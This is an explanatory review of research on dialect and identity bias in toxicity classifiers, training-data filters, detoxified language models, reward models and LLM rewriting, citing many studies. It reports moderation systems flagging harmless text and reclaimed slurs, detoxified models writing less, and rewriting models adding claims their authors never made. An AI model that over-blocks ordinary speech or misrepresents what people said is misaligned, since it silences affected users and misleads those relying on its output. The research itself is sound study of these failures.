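Suppose annotators label 10,000 tweets, and a tenth of the tweets in each dialect are abusive. They correctly label every abusive tweet, but they also mark 30 percent of the harmless tweets in African American English (AAE) as abusive, compared with 5 percent of the other harmless tweets.

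| | Tweets | Abusive | Harmless but labeled abusive | Share labeled abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE | 1,000 | 100 | 270 | 37.0% |
| Other English | 9,000 | 900 | 405 | 14.5% |

A classifier trained on these labels will treat AAE vocabulary as evidence of abuse, even though the two groups of tweets are equally abusive. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) adds that the make-up of a site's users and the way researchers choose comments to label can skew a classifier.

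### Measuring unequal errors

A false positive is a harmless text that the classifier flags as toxic. The false-positive rate for a group is

FPR = harmless texts flagged / all harmless texts,

and the false-positive gap is the difference between the rates for two groups. Google's *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework* (2020) explains the idea behind the measure: a moderation system should not be more likely to remove safe comments from one group than from another.

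A classifier that exactly reproduced the hypothetical annotators' labels would have a false-positive rate of 30 percent for AAE and 5 percent for other English. But a researcher who tested it against those same labels would find no false positives, because every tweet it flagged would be labeled abusive. Measurements of the gap between dialects are therefore unreliable when the labels themselves are wrong.

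Matched pairs avoid this problem. The researcher takes two texts that differ only in a group name or dialect and subtracts one toxicity score from the other. The texts don't need labels, as long as they mean the same thing or are equally harmless. *Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (2019) reports a toxicity score of 0.90 for "I hate Justin Timberlake" and 0.69 for "I hate Rihanna".

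### The first studies

Dixon and colleagues used sentence templates to test their classifier. They inserted 51 identity terms, words that name a social group, into harmless templates such as "I am a … person, ask me anything" and toxic ones such as "I hate all …". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. For each term t they compared the false-positive rate with the rate for the whole set, and they added up the differences:

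Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

The sum is zero if the classifier is equally likely to flag a harmless sentence no matter which group the sentence names. The rate at which the original classifier flagged harmless sentences varied widely from term to term.

Sap and colleagues showed that a classifier could discriminate even when the text named no group. They trained one classifier on about 25,000 tweets that other researchers had collected by searching for terms from a hate-speech database, and another on about 100,000 tweets. A separate model estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The first classifier labeled 46.3 percent of the non-offensive tweets in African American English (AAE) offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in what the study calls White-aligned English. The second wrongly labeled 26.0 percent of AAE tweets and 4.5 percent of White-aligned tweets abusive.

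Overall accuracy hid the problem, because the first classifier correctly classified 94.3 percent of the AAE tweets and only 87.5 percent of the White-aligned ones. It got 5.7 percent of all AAE tweets wrong, including 46.3 percent of the non-offensive ones, so at most about 12 percent of the AAE tweets can have had a non-offensive label. The classifier scored well by labeling almost all AAE tweets offensive, as the annotators had done, and the 46.3 percent error rate comes from a small part of the data.

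To test whether annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect was the cause, Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. Five crowd workers rated each tweet in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another was also told its likely dialect, and the third was asked to consider the author's likely race. Workers who saw only the tweet judged that AAE tweets could offend someone in 42.5 percent of their ratings. This fell to 33.1 percent when workers were told the likely dialect and 30.1 percent when they were asked to consider race.

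The experiment shows that the labels depend on what annotators know, but not which labels were right, because some workers may have become reluctant to call any AAE tweet offensive. Sap and colleagues mention this possibility and note that three quarters of their workers were white.

In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022) tested which features of African American English (AAE) lead classifiers to flag it. When they replaced the swear words in about 6,000 AAE tweets with milder words of similar meaning, the share flagged fell by roughly 20 to 30 percent. Four kinds of AAE grammar made little difference, so a sentence with "ain't never" is probably less likely to be flagged than "I saw his ass yesterday". Some of the drop was legitimate, though, because the "offensive" label in one of their training sets covers any profanity, even when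 it hurts no one.

*Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) examines a harder case, in which the words really are insults. It draws on linguistic research into "mock impoliteness", which LGBTQ people use among themselves to cope with hostility. Two drag queens who greet each other with an insult may be expressing affection, and a classifier that scores only the words cannot detect this. A later audit of moderation services reports that the study found Perspective systematically over-flagged LGBTQ communities. Better knowledge of a dialect would not fully solve this, because the same insult from a stranger could be real abuse.

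### Commercial moderation services

That audit is the broadest test of commercial services so far. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. The table shows the services' false-positive rates on three collections of text, and the share of hateful texts each missed in ToxiGen, a partly machine-written collection with few slurs.

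| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | FPR, HateXplain | FPR, ToxiGen | Hate missed, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 44.2% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 76.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 61.2% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 41.1% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 42.3% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

A service can have a low false-positive rate just because it flags very little. Perspective almost never flagged harmless ToxiGen texts, but it missed three quarters of the hateful ones.

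The rates for some groups were much worse. Google's service flagged up to 99 percent of the harmless ToxiGen texts about some groups, and Jewish and disabled people were the worst affected. It flagged 385 of the 400 texts about Jewish people. Only half of the 400 were hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones.

Hartmann and colleagues also estimated how much each word contributed to a wrong decision and read a sample of 928 false positives. Neutral statements flagged only because they named a group made up between 6 percent (Perspective) and 27 percent (Microsoft) of a service's errors. Dialect accounted for 1 to 7 percent and reclaimed slurs for up to 10 percent. These shares depend on what the collections contain, so dialect could account for many more of the errors on a site where many people write in AAE.

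Perspective was still running in early December 2026, but Jigsaw stopped accepting new access requests in February and offers no direct help with moving to another service. Findings about Perspective will soon matter mainly for interpreting the many datasets and experiments that relied on it.

### Whether the gaps reflect real differences

A false-positive gap does not prove that a classifier is biased. One group's harmless texts may contain more borderline cases, such as quotations of hate speech by people who object to it, and even an unbiased classifier would make more errors on those. Comparing whole populations raises a similar problem. Sap and colleagues found that their classifiers were more than twice as likely to flag AAE tweets as White-aligned ones in a collection of 56 million tweets. Because the tweets had no toxicity labels, they had to assume that the average tweet is equally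 toxic in both dialects, and they acknowledge that testing this would require a deep understanding of each community's norms.

Matched pairs of sentences isolate the effect of a group name because everything else in the sentence stays the same. Hartmann and colleagues replaced names of minority groups with names of the corresponding majority, using 34 pairs of neutral terms in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Terms for LGBTQ people raised the toxicity score in every service and in both sets of sentences. "Gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to push many harmless sentences over a cut-off. The effects for women and Black people were fairly small, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service showed the least bias overall.

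The matched pairs partly supported the objection in one case. Google's service had extreme false-positive rates for texts about Muslims, but inserting Muslim identity terms raised its scores much less than the researchers expected. They suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the errors. Differences between the collections' texts about each group could also explain them.

Swapping one group name for another sometimes changes more than the name, as with "white pride" and "Black pride," which have very different histories. Hartmann and colleagues reduced this problem by using mostly short, simple sentences, but these are less like real posts. Pairs that differ in dialect are even harder to construct, because someone who knows the dialect has to confirm that both sentences mean the same thing. Sap and colleagues took two pairs from a linguist's work on AAE. Perspective gave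 "I saw his ass yesterday" a score of 95 percent and "I saw him yesterday" 6 percent. It gave a greeting with the n-word 90 percent and "What's up, bro!" 7 percent. Real differences between groups of speakers cannot explain these results, but two pairs are too few to estimate how often the error occurs.

### Language models as judges, and reclaimed slurs

Platforms are now replacing dedicated classifiers with large language models, which can read a written policy. These models are also biased, although they might be expected to understand dialect better. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) summarises earlier research in which models such as GPT-4 described African Americans positively when a prompt mentioned race, but made negative associations when it suggested race only through dialect. A model may therefore pass a test that names groups explicitly but fail one that uses dialect.

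*Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (2024) proposes checking for dialect bias by giving an LLM judge the same statements in standard and dialectal versions. The paper measures the judge's consistency across versions separately from its agreement with human raters. This is useful because a judge could agree with people about most texts and still change its verdict when only the dialect changes.

Reclaimed slurs, which members of a targeted group use among themselves in a friendly or proud way, are a still harder test. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people from the relevant communities to judge 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word (for women) and the f-word (for gay men). The annotators said whether a moderation system should report each post if the author belonged to the group, and whether it should if the author did not.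 The researchers then calculated

(1/n) Σ |hᵢ − pᵢ|,

where hᵢ is the share of annotators who wanted post i reported and pᵢ is Perspective's score for an attack on identity. A lower number means closer agreement. The last column of the table shows how far the annotators agreed with one another about whether a slur was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance.

| Slur | Distance if author is in the group | Distance if author is outside it | Agreement among annotators |
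|---|---|---|---|
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 | −0.03 |
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Perspective scored posts containing the n-word as if their authors were not Black, and gave none of them a score below 0.40. One of its largest errors on posts containing the f-slur was on a post about smoking 20 cigarettes, which used the word in its British slang sense.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four general-purpose language models, including GPT-4o, and four moderation systems on the same posts. Their agreement with the majority of annotators ranged from slightly below chance to 0.30, and the moderation systems did no better overall than the general-purpose models. WildGuard, which screens requests to chatbots, wrongly flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. LlamaGuard 3 often flagged reclaimed uses as hate, although its written policy covers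 only content that demeans or dehumanises people.

Chance and Chang stress that the systems did worst on the n-word, and they worry that this places a disproportionate burden on Black users. The concern is reasonable, but the annotators' own disagreement probably explains part of the result. They agreed least about the n-word, where the systems did worst, and most about the b-word, where the systems did best. When members of a community agree no more often than they would by chance, even an excellent judge may not match the majority. Most of the systems tested also date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

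### What the remedies have achieved

Balancing the training data is the remedy with the clearest measured effect. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 harmless passages containing the affected identity terms from Wikipedia articles. They added enough for each term that comments containing it were toxic no more often than other comments of similar length. The sum of false-positive differences fell from 74.13 to 52.94, while adding the same number of random passages raised it slightly, to 77.72. The classifier's ability to rank ordinary comments by toxicity hardly changed.

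These figures presumably add up the ten training runs of each model, because a sum over 51 terms cannot exceed 51 if each rate lies between 0 and 1. If so, the average term's false-positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 14.5 percentage points before the change and 10.4 afterwards. More than two thirds of the bias remained, and the 2024 audit found that commercial services still had the same weakness.

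Better labels are the obvious remedy for dialect bias. Sap and colleagues found that a short notice about dialect can change annotators' decisions, but their experiment did not test whether a classifier trained on the new labels would make fewer errors. Harris and colleagues cite an earlier finding that correcting the training data reduces bias against AAE more than common methods of debiasing a model during training do. For reclaimed slurs, relabelling is limited because even annotators from the community do not agree on a single correct answer.

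A developer using a language model can instead use the prompt to explain the difference between reclaimed and derogatory use. Chance and Chang added definitions of both and measured the change in F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when a system finds more of the reclaimed uses and wrongly includes fewer derogatory ones. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for four systems, including GPT-4o, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat.

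Even the gains may be misleading. ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, improved from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence to its policy saying that reclaimed language is allowed. Its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model became more lenient without getting better at telling the two apart. The larger fall for reclaimed uses suggests that it may have become slightly better at this, while letting more real abuse through.

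Information about the author should help more, but an estimate of it made little difference in one test on Italian and Spanish tweets. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) trained a model to estimate from a user's tweet and profile whether the user was LGBTQ. Combining this estimate with a hate-speech detector worked about as well as a standard classifier without it. A guess from a short profile may be too unreliable to help, and a platform that adopted the method would have to infer its users' sexuality. A tool that only suggests rewrites needs such guesses less, because the writer knows how they meant the word and can reject the suggestion.

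## What filtering removes from training data and language models

Developers use toxicity classifiers and simple word lists to filter the text that language models learn from. A mistake can remove millions of documents without their authors knowing, whereas someone whose forum comment is wrongly flagged may notice and complain. The removal may also leave the model worse at understanding people who write as those authors do.

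### How filters choose documents

Much of the text used to train language models comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A blocklist filter removes pages that contain any word on a list, and a classifier filter removes pages with a toxicity score above a cut-off.

Blocklists remove long pages more often than short ones because long pages have more chances to contain a listed word. If each word independently has a probability q of being on the list, a page of n words passes the filter with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. With q at one in 10,000, a 300-word page passes 97 percent of the time and a 3,000-word page 74 percent of the time. In C4, the training corpus for the language model T5, the blocklist removed about 8 percent of the documents but 21 percent of the text, so the removed documents were longer than average.

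How much a classifier removes depends on the cut-off. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) scored C4 with Perspective in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. A cut-off of 0.2 kept 85 percent of the documents, 0.1 kept 57 percent and 0.05 kept 22 percent. Most of the documents the strictest filter removed cannot have been very toxic, because only 0.6 percent of C4 scored 0.5 or higher.

### The audit of C4

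C4's creators removed every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list, originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's autocomplete suggestions, includes "sex" as well as slurs. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared C4 with a version that had gone through every filter except this one.

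When 100,000 of the removed documents were sorted into 50 clusters by vocabulary, only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics.

The researchers estimated dialect with a model trained on 60 million tweets and US census data. The model gives each document a probability for each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned the document to the most probable one.

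| Most probable variety | Share removed by the blocklist |
|---|---|
| AAE | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

In the finished corpus, 97.8 percent of documents were White-aligned and 0.07 percent were AAE. The blocklist explains only part of this imbalance. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, found that AAE made up 0.11 percent of the version without the blocklist, or about one document in 900 instead of one in 1,400. They suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

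They also give a reason to doubt the 42 percent figure. Three native speakers of AAE with training in linguistics read documents that the dialect model had labeled AAE. They found features of the dialect in 45 percent of the documents to which the model gave an AAE probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and in 23 percent of those above 0.9. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and names of musicians such as Lil Wayne. So the 42 percent applies to pages whose vocabulary resembles that of AAE tweets, and the rate for pages written by AAE speakers could be higher or lower.

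Grammar provides some further evidence that the blocklist affects the dialect. Deas and colleagues used another model to look for 17 grammatical constructions, such as "he running" for "he is running", in the documents that might contain AAE. All 17 became less frequent after the blocklist was applied. The list contains no grammatical constructions, so pages with these constructions must have contained listed words more often than other pages.

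For sexual orientation, Dodge and colleagues measured the link between an identity term and removal by pointwise mutual information:

PMI = log [P(term and removed) / (P(term) · P(removed))].

This measure is zero if the blocklist removes documents containing the term at the average rate and positive if it removes them more often. Of the 22 terms checked, those for sexual orientation had the strongest link with removal. This ranking does not show what share of documents about gay people the blocklist removed. "Heterosexual" was also among the most affected terms, which suggests that the blocklist disproportionately removes discussion of sexuality in general.

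The researchers then read a sample of 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22 percent of those with "lesbian" and 36 percent of those with "gay" to be non-offensive or non-sexual. Most of the documents were roughly what the filter was meant to catch, but several of the others were about same-sex marriage or dating. An article on marriage law could be removed just for containing the word "sex". Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering web text with blocklists.

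### Filters since C4

The problem persists in later corpora. Deas and colleagues examined 12 open corpora and found that AAE made up at most 0.18 percent of the documents in each. They also tested 16 newer filters, which judged language, toxicity or general quality. On web pages from one large collection, 13 of the 16 were more likely to remove AAE than White-aligned English.

That result may exaggerate the bias against AAE speakers. The researchers used the same dialect model to choose the AAE pages, taking those with a probability of at least 0.8. At that threshold, annotators had found AAE features in less than a third of the C4 texts, so the filters may have been right to reject some of the pages, such as lists of search terms. In another experiment with texts from known AAE sources, 11 of the 16 filters were more likely to keep transcripts of conversations than tweets or song lyrics,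 so the filters respond to genre as well as dialect.

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) studied who is mentioned in the removed text in *What Are They Filtering Out?* They took five samples of about 100,000 pages each from Common Crawl and matched the people named in them to a database that lists each person's gender and origin. "Post-colonial" in their study covers people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. The table shows the share of mentions that five of their seven filters removed.

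| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's blocklist | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| FastText toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Hate-speech word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 12.7% | 15.1% | 11.2% | 17.2% |

C4's blocklist and the FastText classifier removed mentions of women at about two to three times the rate of mentions of men. But the classifiers removed less than 1 percent of the mentions of any group, and Perspective's removal rates were almost equal across groups. These rates are not comparable with the 42 percent for AAE because they are for single sentences, whereas C4's creators removed whole documents.

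Some of the difference in how the harm filters treat mentions of men and women is intentional. Among the Western women whose mentions they removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor. Other removals look like mistakes. For example, "married to" was one of the five most frequent matches for the hate-speech word list.

The filter based on similarity to Wikipedia is meant to select for quality, not safety. It removed far more text than the harm filters and affected men more, but it kept about 90% of the sentences that the harm filters flagged. Using it to remove abuse would discard a lot of ordinary text and leave most of the abuse in the data.

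The study covers only people with an entry in the database, so it does not show how filtering affects dialects or sentences about "gay people" or "Muslims" in general.

### Rewriting toxic text instead of dropping it

Rewriting could in principle avoid these losses, because a document about same-sex marriage would stay in the corpus with only its offensive words changed. *Detoxification for LLM* tests such a method on a dataset of hate speech.

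A language model with 3 billion parameters rewrites each text, following a prompt that asks for harmful content to be made reasonable. A smaller model, trained on the hate speech itself, serves as a guide to what to avoid. At each step, the system measures the distance δ between the two models' probabilities for the next word and computes

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ)),

which lies between 0 and 1. The value of α sets how many words the system suppresses and how strongly. It chooses the words that the toxic model favours most compared with the rewriting model. When the two models agree, the system interferes very little.

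The system writes 18 versions of each text, three at each of six levels of randomness, and keeps the one with the highest value of

λ(1 − T) + (1 − λ)S,

where T is the toxicity score from a classifier called Detoxify, S is the embedding similarity to the original and λ is 0.5. This is a weighted sum, so low toxicity can make up for lost meaning.

The researchers then fine-tuned existing models on 640 of the rewrites. They did not train a model from scratch on a rewritten corpus, although the method is intended for that too. They had each model continue each toxic prompt 25 times and counted how often at least one continuation scored above 0.5 on Detoxify. They compared their method with *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025), which fine-tunes models on synthetic text that is likely under an ordinary model and unlikely under a toxic one. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice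 test of general knowledge, before and after training on the rewrites.

| Model | Untreated | UniDetox | Trained on rewrites | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 49.4% → 46.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 47.2% → 44.2% |

The reductions in toxicity are large, and the loss of general knowledge is small. However, Detoxify was used both to select the rewrites and to evaluate the models trained on them, so some of the improvement may reflect quirks in how that classifier scores text.

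The researchers also checked for empty or evasive output. The rewrites were slightly longer than the originals, averaging 35.6 tokens (words or parts of words) compared with 34.0. The researchers searched for phrases such as "as an AI", followed up with a manual review, and found no refusals in the rewrites or in the output of the GPT2-XL model trained on them.

The trained model's continuations were shorter, however. The average length fell from 17.9 to 16.4 tokens, the share with ten tokens or fewer rose from 4.6 to 9.1 percent, and the number of empty continuations rose from 723 to 1,073 out of 63,625. The variety of two-word sequences also fell by about half. The researchers conclude that the model did not collapse, which is correct if collapse means producing nothing useful, but training seems to have made it write less in response to toxic prompts.

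The study did not measure whether the rewrites kept dialect or identity terms, and one of its measures improves when identity terms are removed. The researchers treated the 50 most characteristic word stems in the hate speech as toxic vocabulary, including "gay", "black" and "jews". They reported a 40 percent drop in these stems in the model's output as a sign of success, but a model that had only stopped mentioning gay people would also show a drop.

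The paper's five sample rewrites show several kinds of error. A threat to stab a Muslim family became "Every time I see your family, I just want to intervene harshly", which removes the family's religion but keeps a veiled threat. "Noisy black chicks" became "noisy chicks". An angry remark about foreigners became "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on", which reverses its meaning. A claim that Jews are in charge, which used a slur, became "the Jews have taken control". That rewrite still names the group, but it also keeps the conspiracy theory and makes it sound more respectable. Filtering out the text would have been better in this case.

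### What happens to a model that is steered away from toxicity

Instead of changing the training data, a developer can steer a finished model away from toxic output. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested what this does to language that minorities use. They applied four techniques to GPT-2 medium, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019:

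- **DAPT** trains the model further on non-toxic text so that it forgets toxic language.
- **PPLM** uses a toxicity classifier that reads the model's internal activity and adjusts that activity before each word.
- **GeDi** combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model. A setting called ω controls how strongly it steers.
- **Output filtering** generates ten continuations and returns the one that a classifier finds least toxic.

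All four relied on online comments that people had labeled toxic or non-toxic, so they may have picked up the labels' bias against dialect and group names.

The main measure was perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text that someone else wrote. For a text of N words, it is

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)],

where p is the probability that the model gives to each word after reading the words before it. A model that gives every word a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, as if it were guessing among 50 equally likely words. Lower is better.

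Xu and colleagues measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in AAE, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and 1,000 other non-toxic tweets with identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". Under PPLM, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on the tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3-fold on those with identity terms. These two sets covered different topics, so the identity terms may not explain the whole difference.

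The comparison between dialects is cleaner because the tweets in both dialects have the same meaning. Before any steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAE as on White-aligned English. As GeDi steering got stronger, the ratio rose to almost 400.

They also asked crowd workers to judge what the models wrote. Each model received the first halves of 50 tweets in each dialect and continued each one for 30 tokens. Three workers compared each continuation with one from the original GPT-2. All four techniques reduced toxicity, but every technique except DAPT produced less fluent text, and more than 80 percent of the workers found GeDi's continuations less relevant to the topic than the original model's.

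The results were worse for AAE on relevance, fluency and style. Workers preferred GeDi's continuations for relevance half as often with AAE prompts as with White-aligned ones. For one tweet about confronting a man who disrespected a woman, GeDi continued the White-aligned version with a coherent but odd clause about what she should wear, and the AAE version with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

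### How far the result can be trusted

The original model was already worse on AAE, but this cannot explain why the gap grew. If steering had raised perplexity by the same factor in both dialects, the ratio would have stayed at about three. The gap may have grown because steering does more damage on text the model already predicts poorly, whatever the dialect.

Welbl and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on versions of C4 filtered with Perspective, then compared their loss (the logarithm of perplexity) with that of a standard model trained on unfiltered C4. The standard model had a loss of 5.53 on AAE tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones, or perplexities of about 250 and 120. Filtering increased the loss on both, but more on AAE.

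Filtering also created gaps where the standard model had none. The standard model's loss was almost the same on Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors, at 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering increased the loss more for sentences about women. The standard model was better at predicting text about Hispanic Americans than text about European Americans, yet filtering increased the loss more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about any other ethnic group. So the damage is not limited to text that a model already predicts poorly.

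Xu and colleagues adapted their models with online comments but tested them on tweets. They acknowledge that this mismatch probably caused some of the increase in perplexity. It could also have raised perplexity more on AAE tweets than on White-aligned tweets, if AAE tweets differ more from the comments. Welbl and colleagues partly avoided this mismatch by filtering a broad web corpus and including Wikipedia sentences in their tests. However, their strictest filter left less than a quarter of the documents, which could itself have hurt the model. They saw no sign that the model had overfitted the smaller corpus, but comparing it with a model trained on a random sample of the same size would show more clearly how much of the damage came from removing particular kinds of text.

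A model can be bad at predicting people's words and still write usable sentences. Its perplexity becomes enormous if it gives almost no probability to the words people actually wrote. At GeDi's default setting, ω = 30, perplexity was nearly infinite, so Xu and colleagues used ω = 0.3 in their main comparison. The ratio of almost 400 therefore shows that stronger steering widens the gap, but not that the model became 400 times less useful to AAE speakers.

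Perplexity can also miss a serious bias. Output filtering leaves the underlying model alone, so Xu and colleagues found no change in its perplexity. Even if a researcher takes the filter into account, Welbl and colleagues prove that a filter which always accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts cannot increase the loss per word by more than

−(1/n) ln ε,

where n is the length of the text. If the filter accepts one text in 100 and each text has 100 words, the limit is 0.046, which means that perplexity rises by less than 5 percent. A filter could reject every text about women and stay within that limit. A large rise in perplexity is thus evidence of a problem, but a small one does not rule it out.

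Human judgements are more direct, and the two studies differ on them. Welbl and colleagues' raters found little change in how grammatical, comprehensible or consistent the detoxified models' continuations were. But these were continuations of general web text, so the result doesn't contradict what Xu and colleagues found for AAE. When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, they asked about toxicity, and the strictest filter reduced it in both dialects. Filtering may therefore bring AAE speakers some benefit as well as harm.

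Pushing toxicity scores lower may eventually suppress harmless language without making the output less toxic. After strong detoxification, human raters disagreed with most of Perspective's high toxicity scores. Among the most heavily filtered model's continuations that still scored above 0.5, 30 percent contained the word "gay". Further training to lower these scores would largely teach the model to avoid that word.

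### Newer models

GPT-2 is far weaker than the models people use now, and developers have mostly replaced techniques such as PPLM and GeDi with training on human preferences. In this training, a reward model learns to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and the language model learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. A bias in the reward model could therefore affect everything the language model writes.

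*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. A program translated the prompts and replies into AAE using rules that native speakers had checked. All 17 models chose the better reply less often in AAE, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. When asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model correctly scored the refusal higher. When the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the reply that gave a PIN higher.

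The reward models also gave AAE replies lower scores than the same replies in White-aligned English, even when the prompt was in AAE. Training on such scores would teach a language model to answer AAE speakers in White-aligned English. Some users may want this. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAE as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

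The evidence that reward models generally score AAE lower is weaker for human-written text. On 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, six models scored White-aligned English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. Native speakers had rated some of the automatic translation rules only moderately natural, so awkward wording may explain the lower scores for translated AAE. However, the human-written texts were mostly tweets without a prompt, which reward models are not designed to score.

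Unlike Xu and colleagues' experiment, this work does not compare the same model before and after detoxification. The bias could come from the reward models' original training data, which contained little AAE, or from the human preferences they learned. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) argues that both data filtering and preference training may worsen dialect bias. In their survey, Dan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about current detoxification techniques and call for tests of whether models preserve style and cultural content.

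There is therefore good evidence that the older techniques harmed some models' handling of AAE and of text about minorities, but it does not establish how large the effect is in the leading models of late 2026. A developer could find out by testing a model on matched AAE and White-aligned texts before and after safety training, with AAE speakers judging the replies. Outsiders usually cannot run this test because they have access only to the finished model, and they often cannot audit the training data either. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports and found that most of the recent ones described harm filters only vaguely or, like those for GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention any.

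## What rewriting does to dialect, group names and personal voice

Unlike a filter, a rewriting system produces a new version of the text that anyone can compare with the source. Researchers have seldom made this comparison for dialect or group names, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as translating between dialects or polishing a draft.

### Arabic dialects in AraDetox

The most extensive data on detoxification and dialect are in Arabic. Most Arabic speakers talk, and often post online, in a regional dialect, and use Modern Standard Arabic for news and formal writing. In *AraDetox*, El-Haj (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each rewrite 10,500 abusive posts into each of four varieties: Modern Standard, Gulf, Levantine and Egyptian Arabic, for a total of 84,000 rewrites. El-Haj instructed the models to remove insults, slurs and threats, keep the target, stance and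 sentiment, and write from the original author's perspective.

Three native speakers, of Saudi, Jordanian and Egyptian Arabic, then judged the rewrites of 300 posts without knowing that models had written them. El-Haj also ran three sentiment classifiers on the whole dataset. The classifiers labeled 72 to 75 percent of the original posts negative, and the last column of the table shows how far that share fell after rewriting.

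| Rewrites | Offence removed | Meaning preserved | New content added | Fall in negative sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, Standard Arabic | 87% | 86% | 13% | 21–23 points |
| GPT-5, three dialects | 87–88% | 92% | 24–25% | 2–6 points |
| Gemini, Standard Arabic | 93% | 93% | 12% | 15–19 points |
| Gemini, three dialects | 92% | 89–92% | 14–18% | 3–7 points |

The ratings are good, but El-Haj had cleaned up the dataset before it was rated. When a model refused, summarised the post or substantially changed its meaning, El-Haj had the model try again, so the first attempts were presumably worse.

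The raters also accepted rewrites that added things the author had not said. For GPT-5's Gulf versions, 91.6 percent of judgements were that the meaning survived, and 24.8 percent were that the rewrite added something. These figures total more than 100, so in at least 16 percent of cases the rewrite must have passed as faithful despite an addition. In one post, the author calls atheists cows. GPT-5's dialect versions call atheists' thinking shallow and add that their arguments always go round in circles, although the author had not mentioned their arguments.

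Rewriting posts in Standard Arabic removed far more negativity than rewriting them in dialect. Gemini's Standard Arabic rewrites were about as long as its dialect rewrites, so length does not explain the difference. The classifiers may score formal wording as calm regardless of what it describes, and nobody rated how angry the rewrites sounded. But all three classifiers showed the same pattern, and one of the sample posts fits it. Its writer tells a woman to eat shit, "with my love". GPT-5's Standard Arabic version is "With all due respect, I disagree with you", while its dialect versions keep the sarcastic "with my love" and complain about her behaviour. A platform that set its system to write Standard Arabic might remove people's anger as well as their dialect.

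None of these results shows that an author's own dialect survives, because the prompt specified the same four varieties for every post, whatever the author had used. One of the ten source collections is Tunisian, and each of its posts has four rewrites, none in Tunisian Arabic.

The raters did not judge dialect either, and El-Haj compared the rewrites' vocabulary with samples of real dialect writing. Each of Gemini's versions was closest to the intended variety, but GPT-5's Gulf and Levantine versions were closest to Egyptian. El-Haj thinks this is probably because the informal varieties share vocabulary, and cautions that the comparison cannot show whether the dialect sounds native.

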